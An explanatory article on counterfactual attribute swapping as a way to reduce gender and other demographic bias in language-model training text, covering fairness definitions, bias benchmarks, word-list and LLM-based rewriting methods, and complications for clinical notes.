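# Counterfactual attribute swapping to reduce bias in language training text, and its limits in medicine

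## What kind of bias is swapping meant to remove?

Counterfactual attribute swapping is a way to reduce bias in language software by editing the text it learns from. A program finds words that mark a person's group, such as pronouns, names or religious terms, and replaces them with words for another group, leaving the rest unchanged. For example, "He is a doctor" becomes "She is a doctor". Training text that contains both sentences pairs the job equally often with each pronoun. Two research groups working on gender and occupations developed the method independently in 2018, and researchers have since used the same kind of swapped pairs to test finished models. Swapping is harder in medicine because a patient's sex is linked to anatomy, diagnosis and treatment as well as to stereotypes.

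### Associations learned from text

A language model is a program that estimates how likely each word is to come next, given the words before it. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the words that actually follow in a large body of text more probable. If "doctor" appears near "he" more often than near "she" in that text, copying the imbalance improves the model's predictions. In *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018) report that "doctor" had a log-probability of −9.72 after "He is a" and −9.77 after "She is a", which makes it about 5% more likely after the male pronoun. "Nurse" was about 2% more likely after the female one. These gaps are small, but Lu and colleagues also found that gender bias grew during training as the prediction error fell.

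Language software usually stores each word as a word embedding, a list of numbers computed from the contexts in which the word appears. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied embeddings built from Google News articles, with 300 numbers per word. The difference between the lists for "man" and "woman" roughly matches the difference between those for "king" and "queen", which is useful for solving analogies. The same arithmetic pairs "father" with "doctor" and "mother" with "nurse". Simply counting phrases would miss the association between "nurse" and women, because writers tend to leave out what they take for granted, making "male nurse" several times more frequent than "female nurse". The embeddings still place "nurse" closer to the female words because of all the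 other words that surround it.

Gender bias can also affect the associations between words that have no gender themselves. In the same embedding, "receptionist" lies much closer to "softball" than to "football", and Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed 67% of its link with "softball" to gender. They call this indirect bias. Swapping has difficulty removing it, because a program that exchanges "he" and "she" leaves "receptionist" and "softball" unchanged.

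Recent models still show the doctor and nurse pattern. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) lists the most likely pronoun for a range of occupations in ten models. It is "he" for a doctor in eight of them and "she" for a nurse in nine. According to *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026), post-training (the stages that turn a raw model into an assistant) makes models describe people as female more often across occupations, but the raw model's stereotypes persist.

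Associations like these matter most when they affect how a model performs a task. Many tasks use a classifier, a model that sorts each input into one of a fixed set of categories, such as toxic or harmless. A classifier learns from examples labeled with the correct answer. Developers often fine-tune a general language model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for the task. The fine-tuned model can keep associations that the general model learned.

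Another common task is coreference resolution, working out which words refer to the same person. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", the pronoun refers to the farmer, but a system that relies on stereotypes will attach it to the nurse. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced WinoBias, a set of test sentences about people in various occupations, and ran three kinds of coreference system on it. On average, the systems scored 21.1 points higher on F1, a standard accuracy measure from 0 to 100, when the pronoun fitted the stereotype. Stereotypes also affect translation. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Gaut and colleagues, 2019) cites a case in which "He is a nurse. She is a doctor." was translated into Hungarian and back, and the pronouns were exchanged.

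### The same person in another group

Swapping rests on a particular idea of what it means to treat someone fairly. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. In symbols, take a person who belongs to group $a$ and has the other facts $x$ on record. A prediction is counterfactually fair to that person if

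$$\Pr(\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid x, a) = \Pr(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid x, a)$$

for every outcome $y$ and every other group $a'$ to which the person could have belonged. Here $\hat{Y}_{a'}$ is the prediction that the same person would have received as a member of $a'$. To work it out, one sets the group to $a'$ and lets everything that the group causes change along with it, while background factors that nobody observes stay fixed.

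Leaving the group out of the data is not enough to meet this standard. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also like red cars, but are no more aggressive or accident-prone than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by car colour overcharges them, even if it never looks at race. In a simple linear version of the example, adding race to the calculation makes the price counterfactually fair.

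The definition needs a causal model of how group membership affects everything else about a person, and for a paragraph of ordinary prose there is rarely one to hand. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, therefore proposed a narrower test, counterfactual token fairness. It asks that a classifier's score $f$ stay nearly the same when only the identity words change:

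$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \epsilon$$

where $x'$ is any swapped version of the text $x$ and $\epsilon$ is the permitted difference. Their standard example is a toxicity classifier that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. Training on swapped text aims to close gaps of this kind. Running a finished model on both versions of a text and comparing the outputs is a swap test, and the share of pairs on which the answer changes is the flip rate.

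The narrower version leaves out the consequences of belonging to a group. Garg and colleagues say that they manipulate words in a text, not the identities of people. When Kusner and colleagues change a person's group, the consequences of belonging to it change too, but a program that swaps a pronoun leaves any consequences described in the text unchanged. This matters more in a medical record, which is full of such consequences, than in a remark about "some people", which has hardly any.

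Both definitions apply to one case at a time. The main alternative compares error rates across whole groups. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defines equal opportunity as equal true positive rates, meaning that people who deserve the good outcome should receive it equally often in every group. A stricter version, equalized odds, also requires equal false positive rates.

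Group measures and swap tests can give very different results, as an invented example shows. A classifier screens job applications from 100 qualified men and 100 qualified women and passes 80 of each, so the true positive rate is 80% in both groups and equal opportunity holds. But the classifier gives extra points for male pronouns, and the women in this pool happen to have records strong enough to make up the difference. When the pronouns are swapped, 20 of the men who passed fail and 15 of the women who failed pass, so 35 of the 200 answers change, a flip rate of 17.5%. A second classifier ignores pronouns entirely, so its flip rate is zero. But it marks down career breaks, which more of the women have, and it passes 80 of the men and 60 of the women.

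The second kind of failure occurs in practice. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) trained classifiers to guess people's occupations from online biographies. The gap in true positive rates between men and women correlated with the existing gender imbalance in each occupation. Removing first names and pronouns left some of the bias in place, because other words in the biographies acted as proxies for gender.

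### Bias in the model and bias in its results

Studies of swapping measure two kinds of bias. Intrinsic bias is bias inside a model, in its embeddings or in the probabilities it gives to words. Extrinsic bias, such as the WinoBias gap, is bias in the model's results on a task. The studies often use three intrinsic tests.

The oldest of them is the Sentence Encoder Association Test, or SEAT, from *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019). It places words in nearly empty sentences such as "This is a [word]", and the model turns each sentence into a list of numbers. One version tests whether sentences with men's names lie closer to career words and sentences with women's names closer to family words. Each name's score is its average similarity to the career words minus its average similarity to the family words. The effect size is the difference between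 the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and zero means no measured association. May and colleagues warn that SEAT can detect bias but cannot show its absence. Its results can also be erratic, as when two closely related tests, one pairing gender with mathematics and art and the other with science and art, gave p-values of 0.00001 and 0.14 on the same model, BERT.

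*StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) is a set of nearly 17,000 multiple-choice items written by crowdworkers, each with a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an unrelated option. For "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", the options are "soft", "determined" and "fish". The stereotype score is the percentage of items on which the model gives the stereotyped option a higher probability than the anti-stereotyped one, and the ideal is 50. A model that picked at random would also score 50, so StereoSet adds a language modelling score, the percentage of comparisons in which the model gives a meaningful option a higher probability than the unrelated one. The ideal for this score is 100. A combined score multiplies the language modelling score by either the stereotype score or 100 minus the stereotype score, whichever is smaller, and divides by 50. For example, a model with a language modelling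 score of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 gets 90 × 40 / 50, or 72.

*CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) omits the unrelated option and uses 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ only in the words naming a group, such as "People who live in trailer parks are alcoholics" and the same claim about people who live in mansions. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the more stereotyped sentence a higher probability, and the ideal is again 50. BERT scored 60.5, and two other models of the period scored 64.1 and 67.0.

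CrowS-Pairs results from different papers are not always comparable, because some papers score different words. Nangia and colleagues scored the words that the two sentences share, given the group words, because a common name like John would otherwise look probable just because it is common. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) scored the differing words instead. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) notes another limitation, which is that the sentences are short and stand alone. A hospital record is longer, and its sentences depend on one another.

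A good intrinsic score does not reliably predict good behaviour on a task. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, compared the two across hundreds of trained models and found no correlation that held across tasks and languages. But a later re-analysis, *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024), found that when both measurements targeted the same bias, they agreed moderately to strongly for coreference, though barely at all for hate speech detection.

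Newer models show a similar gap. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight of them with Chilean surnames that signal high or ordinary social standing. Seven linked the high-status surnames with prestigious schools and universities significantly more than the ordinary ones, in one case by 62 percentage points. Yet when the models scored otherwise identical candidates for jobs, fellowships and the like, the surname made almost no difference in most models, and the strength of the association did not reliably predict the size of the effect. Eight models are too few to show whether this holds generally. Still, a better StereoSet score after training on swapped text is weak evidence about what a model will do in a clinic.

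### Clinical notes, sex and gender

A clinical note is the free text that a doctor, nurse or other clinician writes about a patient, covering the complaint, history, findings, test results and treatment plan. Researchers train models on large collections of notes such as the public database MIMIC-III. *A survey of recent methods for addressing AI fairness and bias* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes biomedical models that classify health conditions or predict death in hospital, length of stay and readmission to intensive care. Stereotypes appear in medical uses of language models too. In *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026), four chatbots had to assign a sex to the patients in short case descriptions, and they made every cardiology patient male and every psychiatry patient female.

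*Sex and gender classification in clinical decision-support tools* (Deb, Lim and colleagues, 2026) sets out the distinction now usual in health research. Sex covers the category assigned at birth, legal status, and biological characteristics such as chromosomes, hormones and reproductive anatomy. Gender is social and covers identity, outward expression and the norms that a society attaches to them. Here, "sex" refers to the patient's body and the category on the record, and "gender" to identity, social role and the words that express them, so "she" and "Mrs" are gender words even in a note about a hysterectomy.

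Medical data rarely distinguish sex from gender. Deb and colleagues examined 84 online clinical calculators that ask for sex or gender and found that 16 mixed them up, most often by asking for gender and offering "male" and "female" as answers. Of the 70 source studies that explicitly reported sex or gender, 55 took it from health records and only 13 relied on patients' own reports. When a program changes "he" to "she" in a note, it is therefore unclear whether it has changed the patient's sex, gender, or both.

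### What swapping takes for granted

Lu and colleagues state the two assumptions that the method depends on. The first is that the new text is plausible, since a swapped sentence that isn't sound in grammar and meaning would train the model on nonsense. The second is label preservation, which means that the correct answer for the original text is still correct for the swapped text. If "the doctor" and "he" refer to the same person in a coreference example, then "the doctor" and "she" refer to the same person in the swapped example, and nobody needs to check the new label.

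For sentences about occupations, both assumptions are usually safe. Garg and colleagues noted exceptions to the second. For example, "That's so gay" is a common insult, unlike "That's so straight", so a toxicity classifier should score them differently. Bolukbasi and colleagues made a related distinction in 2016, when they sorted the analogies in their embedding into stereotyped and appropriate ones. They listed nurse and surgeon as stereotyped, and pairs like queen and king as appropriate, along with ovarian cancer and prostate cancer.

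## How are the swapped sentences made?

The simplest procedures swap words using a list, and the newest have a large language model rewrite the passage. They differ in how they handle a sentence like this invented one: "Sarah is a young nurse, and her husband drives her to work."

### Word lists and grammar

Lu and colleagues named the method counterfactual data augmentation, or CDA, and gave it a formal definition. A training set $D$ consists of pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ is a text and $y$ is its correct label, and $c$ is the swap. The augmented training set is

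$$D \cup \{(c(x), y)\}_{(x, y) \in D}$$

The program keeps every original text and adds a swapped copy with the same label. Suppose a training set has 100 sentences about nurses, 90 with "she" and 10 with "he". After augmentation, it has 100 of each, so the pronoun no longer helps a model predict the job. Most text contains nothing to swap. In the Wikipedia text that Lu and colleagues used for language modelling, only about 7,579 of 36,718 sentences contained a gendered word.

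The basic version of $c$, the naive swap, replaces every word on a word-pair list with its partner. The list includes he/she, husband/wife and sorcerer/sorceress. The program ignores grammar, so it mishandles "her", which can correspond to either "his" or "him". If "her" always becomes "his", the example turns into "Sarah is a young nurse, and his wife drives his to work." If it always becomes "him", the result is "him wife drives him to work".

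The grammar-aware swap uses part-of-speech tags, which mark the grammatical role of each word, to change "her" to "his" where it shows possession and to "him" where it is an object. This can produce a sentence like "Sarah is a young nurse, and his wife drives him to work," where the name doesn't match the male pronouns.

Lu and colleagues' program skips any gendered word that refers to the same person as a proper name, because otherwise it would turn "Queen Elizabeth" into "King Elizabeth." In the example, both uses of "her" refer to Sarah, so they stay as they are. The husband isn't named, so the program still changes "husband" to "wife," which gives "Sarah is a young nurse, and her wife drives her to work." This sentence is grammatical and plausible, but the nurse is still a woman.

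The exception also requires the program to identify which words refer to whom. Lu and colleagues could get this from the human labels in their coreference data. Ordinary text has no such labels, so a program needs an automatic coreference system, which can make the stereotyped errors that WinoBias was built to measure.

### Names and random replacement

According to Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) in *It's All in the Name*, skipping named people could even strengthen a bias. Their example is a text about Tom that continues, "He is a successful and powerful executive". Because "he" refers to Tom, the program copies the text unchanged, so the training data link "he" with "executive" twice.

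This could leave much of the association in the nurse data intact. Suppose that 60 of the 90 sentences with "she" give the woman's name. The copies keep "she" in those 60, change the other 30 to "he", and change the 10 sentences with "he" to "she". The combined data then have 160 sentences with "she" and 40 with "he", so the share of "she" falls from 90% to 80%, whereas a full swap would have brought it to 50%. If all 100 sentences had names, the counts would double and the share would stay at 90%.

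Hall Maudslay and colleagues solved the problem by swapping names too, a step they call the Names Intervention. Each female name is paired with a male name, and a poor match can make the swap ineffective. Matching on frequency alone could pair Taylor, a name used by both men and women, with John, which is almost always male. A man called Taylor would then become John, and his gender would not change. Matching only on how strongly a name signals gender could pair the common name James with the rare name Sybil. Sybil would then appear mostly in contexts where James used to appear, and a model could learn to attach the old male associations to Sybil.

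The matching therefore uses both properties. Hall Maudslay and colleagues took their counts from US Social Security records, which list first names and genders for births after 1879. Each name $i$ becomes a point $v_i$ with two coordinates: how many people of its more common gender have the name, and how many of the other gender do. The program then looks for the one-to-one pairing $\sigma$ of female with male names that makes the total distance smallest:

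$$\min_{\sigma} \sum_i \lVert v_i - v_{\sigma(i)} \rVert$$

A standard algorithm, the Hungarian method, solves this exactly. Hall Maudslay and colleagues ran it on the 2,500 most frequent names of each gender. They also used software that recognises names in context, so the program would not treat every "rose" or "mark" as a person. If the name Sarah were paired with Daniel, the example would become "Daniel is a young nurse, and his wife drives him to work." The sentence is now consistent, and the program no longer needs to work out whom each pronoun refers to.

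Their other change was to stop adding swapped copies, because doubling a text distorts its statistics. Almost every word count is even, and no word occurs exactly once, although many do in natural text. The vocabulary is also too small for the length of the text. Counterfactual data substitution (CDS) instead replaces each document with its swapped version with probability 0.5. The 100 nurse sentences would become about 50 with "she" and 50 with "he". The program makes the choice once per document, since otherwise Sarah could turn into Daniel and back again from one sentence to the next.

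Hall Maudslay and colleagues say the effect of the odd statistics on word embeddings is hard to predict, and they assume that avoiding these statistics is better. A clearer practical advantage is that training on a text of the original length takes about half as long as training on a doubled one.

### Keeping or discarding the original

*Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) describes this choice as one between two-sided and one-sided augmentation. In two-sided augmentation, the model trains on both the original and the swapped text, while in one-sided augmentation it trains only on the swapped text.

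One-sided swapping can also run in only one direction. After reviewing earlier methods, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, built a basic procedure that replaces words for the majority group with words for the minority group, with a probability of 50%, and discards the original sentence.

One-sided swapping evens out how often a corpus mentions each group, but it can make a particular stereotype worse. Most large text collections mention men more often than women, so the program changes men into women. Among the 100 nurse sentences, it would change about 5 of the 10 with "he" and none of the 90 with "she", leaving 95 female nurses and 5 male ones. Görge and colleagues acknowledge that one-sided swapping reduces only the stereotypes attached to the advantaged group. CDS avoids this problem by swapping in both directions.

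### Languages that mark gender differently

Replacing single words works in English because few other words depend on a person's gender. In Spanish, the example is "Sarah es una enfermera joven y su marido la lleva al trabajo." Making the nurse a man changes "una enfermera" to "un enfermero" and "la" to "lo", while "joven" (young) and "su" (her or his) stay the same. Other adjectives do change. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "El ingeniero alemán es muy experto" (the German engineer is very skilled), in which four of the six words change if the engineer is a woman. Hebrew marks gender on verbs as well.

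Their method has four steps. Software first analyses the sentence, finding each word's dictionary form, its gender and number, and the grammatical links between words. It then changes the gender of one noun that refers to a person. A statistical model identifies which other words must change to agree with that noun, and a final model produces their new forms.

The third step is the new part. Let $m_i$ be the gender and number tags of word $i$ in a sentence of $n$ words. The model gives each possible set of tags a probability:

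$$P(m_1, \dots, m_n) = \frac{1}{Z} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i(m_i) \prod_{i \to j} \psi_{ij}(m_i, m_j)$$

The second product runs over the grammatical links, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The factor $\psi_{ij}$ is high when two linked words agree as the grammar requires for their parts of speech and the type of link. The factor $\phi_i$ equals a number $\alpha$ greater than 1 if word $i$ keeps its original tag, and 1 if it doesn't, so a word changes only when better agreement outweighs the loss of $\alpha$. Once "enfermera" is masculine, the article "una" no longer agrees with it, so the article is masculine too in the most probable set of tags.

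Nobody had a collection of paired sentences for testing the method, so native speakers rewrote 136 Spanish and 111 Hebrew sentences by hand. Excluding the noun that started each change, the method produced the right form for about 90% of words in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew. These figures are high partly because many words need no change. Of the words whose gender had to change, the method found about 74% in Spanish and 62% in Hebrew.

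Many of the misses happen because the model follows grammatical links and has no information about which words refer to the same person. In "él es un ingeniero y escritor" (he is an engineer and a writer), it can make "ingeniero" feminine but leave "escritor" masculine. In the sentence about Sarah, it would probably leave "la" feminine for the same reason.

Japanese has no gender agreement like that of Spanish, and the usual words for "young nurse" would suit Sarah or Daniel. Gender appears in third-person pronouns, in nouns such as those for mother and father, and in the word a speaker uses for "I". In *A systematic pipeline for diagnosing and reducing gender-stereotype bias in Japanese PLMs*, Liu and Li (2026) swapped such terms in text for sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text is positive or negative. They adjusted the grammar around the swapped terms and kept the sentiment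 label.

Liu and Li also varied the training procedure. Each sentence has a male and a female variant, and the program picks one at random on every pass through the data. Over several passes the model is likely to train on both, without doubling the size of the training set. They describe the swap as a simple intervention that misses some of the ways Japanese conveys gender, such as honorifics and dialect.

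### A rewriter trained on human examples

Writing rules for every such case is slow. Another approach is to train a model on rewrites made by people. Qian, Ross and colleagues hired 524 crowdworkers for *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (2022), who spent five months rewriting passages from books, Wikipedia and standard language datasets. The collection, PANDA, contains 98,583 pairs of original and rewritten text. Qian and colleagues used it to train a rewriter, a language model with 406 million parameters (its adjustable numbers).

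The rewriter receives a passage, one word in it that refers to a person, and a target group. It changes everything that refers to that person and leaves references to other people unchanged. In one PANDA passage, a crowdworker had to make Queen Victoria a man. She became King Victor, with "he" and "his" throughout, but her mother stayed a woman and Albert stayed a husband. Following this pattern, the example would become something like "Simon is a young nurse, and his husband drives him to work." A word list would also have changed the word "husband."

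This helps with "her", too. One test sentence describes a woman who kisses her friend's cheek before "sliding in next to her". The rewriter turned the woman into a man and correctly left the final "her", which refers to the friend. AugLy, a rule-based tool, produced "him friends cheek", and another, TextFlint, changed nothing. Qian and colleagues compared all three with human rewrites using BLEU, which measures overlapping wording on a scale from 0 to 100. The rewriter scored 86.7, AugLy 80.6 and TextFlint 72.3. The scores are fairly high partly because most words in a passage stay the same in any swap.

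To prepare training data, the program picks one word and one target group at random for each passage, then replaces the original with the rewritten passage. The label stays the same, but the rewrite may introduce false facts, such as a King Victor who never existed. Qian and colleagues accept this for research on fairness but warn against using the rewriter on data for tasks such as detecting misinformation, where names and genders have to be right.

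### Rewriting with large language models

More recent procedures use a general-purpose language model for part of the work. Context-CDA, the method of Parihar and colleagues, begins with an ordinary word-list swap. Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct then rephrases the result and adds context. Training on bare swaps tends to damage a model's language ability, so the rewrite is meant to be more like the text the model was originally trained on. For the running example, the rewrite might add invented details about night shifts and tiredness, as in "After a week of night shifts, the young nurse is too tired to drive, so his wife takes him to work."

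A filter then removes the rewrites that the smaller model, the one to be corrected, finds most uncertain. The program samples several rephrasings of each text and puts those with the same meaning into one group, using a test of whether each implies the other. It adds up the probabilities within each group $C_j$ and computes the semantic entropy over the $n$ groups:

$$SE(x) \approx -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p(C_j \mid x)$$

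If every rephrasing means the same thing, there is one group with probability 1, and the entropy is zero. With four equally likely meanings, it is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. Parihar and colleagues discard the 30% of texts with the highest entropy, a cut-off they chose after also trying 20% and 40%. The filter measures how ambiguous a text is to the model, not whether it is true, so a clear sentence about something impossible could pass. Parihar and colleagues suggest adding fact-checking in future work.

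Görge and colleagues used language models for narrower jobs. Their more careful procedure starts by skipping any sentence that contains a year from 1000 to 2029 or a political or historical keyword such as "president", "war" or "died", since a swap there could falsify the record. It then calculates how many swaps the corpus needs. The measure is a representation score, which compares each group's share of the mentions with an equal share:

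$$DR = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \left| \frac{n_i}{\sum_j n_j} - \frac{1}{M} \right|$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of words for group $i$ and $M$ is the number of groups. The corpus of news, web pages and Wikipedia had 592,243 male words and 235,461 female words. About 72% of these gendered words were male, which gives a score of 0.216, where zero is perfect balance.

A language model picks the best-fitting replacement from the word list in 80% of swaps, and the program picks one at random in the rest to keep some variety. The program then uses a second prompt to have a language model check whether the new sentence is still grammatical and factually correct, and drops the sentence if it isn't. That prompt includes the change from "The lady is pregnant" to "The man is pregnant" as an example of one to reject.

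Some errors get past these checks. In a news sentence about a man called Jackson who had a message for "his friend", both the basic and the careful procedure changed "his friend" to "her friend" but left Jackson's name unchanged. The word lists contain no names, and the program works on one sentence at a time. In the sentence about Sarah, only "husband" belongs to the majority group, so the likely result is "her wife drives her to work", the same as with Lu and colleagues' method seven years earlier.

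### Race, religion and age

The example has four words that mark gender ("Sarah", "husband" and "her" twice) and one that marks age. Nothing in it marks religion or race, except perhaps the name. This is typical of English, because pronouns reveal gender even when it is irrelevant, whereas writers usually mention age or religion because they are relevant. In PANDA, 70.0% of the rewrites concern gender, 14.7% race or ethnicity, and 14.6% age.

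These attributes also have more than two groups, so a word has no single replacement. Qian and colleagues used six racial and ethnic categories from the US census and picked the replacement category at random. Görge and colleagues spread the largest group's surplus evenly over the other groups.

Race is hard to swap with a word list because "black" and "white" usually refer to colours, and some rule-based tools leave them out for that reason. Names therefore matter more, but they are uncertain evidence of race. When crowdworkers were told to make a person called Malcolm African American, some might change the name and others might assume that he already was, and Qian and colleagues accepted both answers. Hall Maudslay and colleagues suggested extending their name matching to race but expected good pairs to be hard to find. Swapping race may also make a text's label wrong. Under some definitions,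 hate speech must target a minority, so an attack rewritten to target the majority would need a different label.

Age often appears as a number or as part of a fixed phrase. In one PANDA passage, the narrator is about to turn eleven, and the task was to make the narrator a young adult. The crowdworker wrote "eighteen" and the rewriter wrote "twenty". In their prompt for choosing replacements, Görge and colleagues recommend changing "young researcher" to "senior researcher" because it sounds natural. By the same logic, Sarah would become a senior nurse, which describes her rank more than her age. In their corpus, a sports star's remark about his relationship with "the kids" became one about "the over-70s".

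Religious terms are often part of an institution's name. A Lutheran credit union became a "satsangi" one under the basic procedure and a Jewish one under the careful one. The prompt includes "The Jewish monk meditated daily" as an example of a good replacement for a sentence about a Buddhist monk.

To measure the quality of the swaps, one person checked 100 sentences for each attribute. The program was counted as correct if it produced a sound new sentence or rightly left the original unchanged.

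| Attribute | Procedure | Relevant sentences replaced | Fall in imbalance score | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Basic | 38% | 44% | 40% |
| Gender | Careful | 16% | 63% | 77% |
| Age | Basic | 34% | 85% | 23% |
| Age | Careful | 2% | 6% | 78% |
| Religion | Basic | 30% | 47% | 6% |
| Religion | Careful | 6% | 7% | 46% |

For gender, the careful procedure balances the corpus more with fewer changes and makes fewer mistakes. For age and religion, it avoids errors mainly by changing very little. Its 78% for age includes many sentences it didn't touch, and the corpus remains almost as unbalanced as before. One checker and 100 sentences make the exact percentages uncertain, but a gap between 6% and 40% for the basic procedure is too large for that to explain. The results come from ordinary news and web text, and swapping looks much easier on made-up sentences like the one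 about Sarah.

### Faults in the word lists

Nearly all of these procedures still depend on a word list, if only to find the sentences to change. Lu and colleagues' list pairs "manager" with "manageress", and Hall Maudslay and colleagues pointed out that this could do harm. "Manager" has become gender-neutral, but the program treats it as male. "She is a manager" becomes "He is a manageress", and "He is a manager" becomes "She is a manageress", so the swapped text never calls a woman a manager. The same list pairs "governor" with "matron" and "tutors" with "governesses", which changes the job as well as the gender.

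Lists also miss variants. One that has "mom" may lack "mum", and "his" can match either "her" or "hers". When Görge and colleagues reviewed a widely used list of 222 gender pairs, only 171 met their criteria, which required each word to refer clearly to one group and carry no stereotype. They then had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, propose new words, and a person checked the results. "Manager" was rejected as ambiguous and "manageress" as archaic. The final list has 142 pairs, but its length may not matter much, because once a list contained the 30 or so most frequent words, adding more barely changed the measured balance of the corpus.

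A list of pairs leaves out people who are neither men nor women. PANDA includes a third option, which would give "their husband drives them to work". But "they" can also refer to several people, or to someone whose gender the writer doesn't know or mention. Qian and colleagues put non-binary and unspecified gender into one category because the text often gives no way to tell them apart.

Other words have no partner. Hall Maudslay and colleagues give "breastfeed" and "uterus" as examples, and a program that works from pairs leaves such words in place while it changes the pronouns around them. Several of the human rewriters also asked what to do about body parts, and the procedure was to change the references to gender and leave the body parts unchanged. Qian and colleagues kept these passages so that the data would include transgender people, and noted that such cases were rare in the samples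 they looked at.

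## Does training on swapped text reduce bias?

Training on swapped text clearly weakens the link between pronouns and occupations when the test swaps the same words that were swapped in the training text. Results on other tests are mixed. Associations among ungendered words largely survive, and in large pre-trained models much of the apparent improvement also appears after similar training on unswapped text.

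### Pronouns and occupations

Lu and colleagues tried the method on two coreference systems and a small language model. To measure bias in the coreference systems, they put about 60 occupations into 20 short sentences such as "The engineer ran because he was late". A system scores how likely it is that "the engineer" and "he" are the same person, then scores the sentence again with "she". Occupation bias is the average gap between the two scores:

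$$\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{o \in O}\left|\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\big(s(t_o)-s(t'_o)\big)\right|$$

Here $s(t_o)$ is the score for occupation $o$ in sentence $t$, $s(t'_o)$ is the score after the swap, and $T$ and $O$ are the sets of sentences and occupations. The absolute value stops a bias towards male engineers from cancelling out a bias towards female nurses.

Both systems learned from the same 2,408 labelled documents, about 1.3 million words. Adding copies made with the grammar-aware swap cut the first system's bias from 3.00 to 1.03. Its F1 on the original test documents went from 67.20 to 67.40, so it lost no accuracy. The second system's bias fell from 2.95 to 0.93, with F1 almost unchanged at 69.02. Lu and colleagues also averaged this system's gaps with their signs kept, and got 2.74 before adding the copies and 0.07 after. Because 2.74 is nearly as large as 2.95, the original system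 must have favoured "he" for most occupations. After training on swapped text, the remaining gaps ran about equally in both directions.

Lu and colleagues compared swapping with an older method from Bolukbasi and colleagues, which finds the direction in the embedding that separates male from female words and removes it from words that should be neutral. This method alone reduced the first system's bias only to 2.03, while combining it with swapping reduced the bias to 0.51. But the combination can overshoot. When they trained the second system on swapped text and then removed the gender direction from its finished embeddings, the bias was 2.03 in favour of "she", and F1 dropped by about three points.

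Bias in the language model is measured as the gap between the log-probabilities of an occupation after "He is a" and after "She is a". The naive swap cut this gap from 0.054 to 0.008, or 85%, and the grammar-aware swap cut it by 46%. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error on new text, rose only from 83.39 to 83.63 with the naive swap and to 84.03 with the grammar-aware swap.

One likely reason the cruder program did better is that the grammar-aware program leaves the pronouns of named people alone. Wikipedia articles, the training text here, are often about named people, so many of the original associations stay in the data. The other reason is that Lu and colleagues made their test pairs with the same naive swap. They pointed out that training on naive swaps should therefore remove the measured bias completely. The training text contained two versions of every sentence, and the test checks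 whether the model treats two such versions alike.

The result is still informative because the test sentences were not in the training data, so the model applied what it had learned from encyclopedia articles to new sentences. It also kept its ability to predict ordinary text. But the test cannot show that the model has stopped associating engineering with men, because a text can indicate that an engineer is a man without using "he", for example by mentioning the name Michael, a beard or years as an altar boy. A model could treat "he" and "she" identically and still associate engineering with these other cues. The test is also not a fair way to choose between swapping programs, because it favours the program that most resembles the test, even if that program makes errors such as changing Queen Elizabeth to King Elizabeth.

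Zhao and colleagues, the other group that developed the method in 2018, tested it on sentences written by people. Their test set, WinoBias, has 3,160 sentences, half for development and half for the final test, and systems are scored on whether they find the right person. The training data came from OntoNotes, a standard collection in which 80% of entities have male pronouns, according to *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2022). Zhao and colleagues swapped male and female entities in a copy of the data, anonymised the names, and trained on both versions. Together with debiased word embeddings, this removed the 21.1-point gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, with no significant loss on the usual coreference tests.

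That is stronger evidence than a smaller gap in internal scores, because the systems made fewer stereotyped mistakes on a real task. But it doesn't isolate the effect of swapping, since the full result also needed the debiased embeddings. The sentences in a WinoBias pair also differ only in the gender of a pronoun. Zhao and colleagues also tested ordinary documents and found no significant difference in accuracy between the OntoNotes development set and a gender-swapped copy of it. This test, too, used the kind of change the system was trained on.

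### Words that the program leaves alone

A good way to avoid this problem is to test associations the swap did not directly target. Hall Maudslay and colleagues did this with word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and on Gigaword, a large news archive. They used the word-level predecessor of SEAT, which gives the same kind of effect size.

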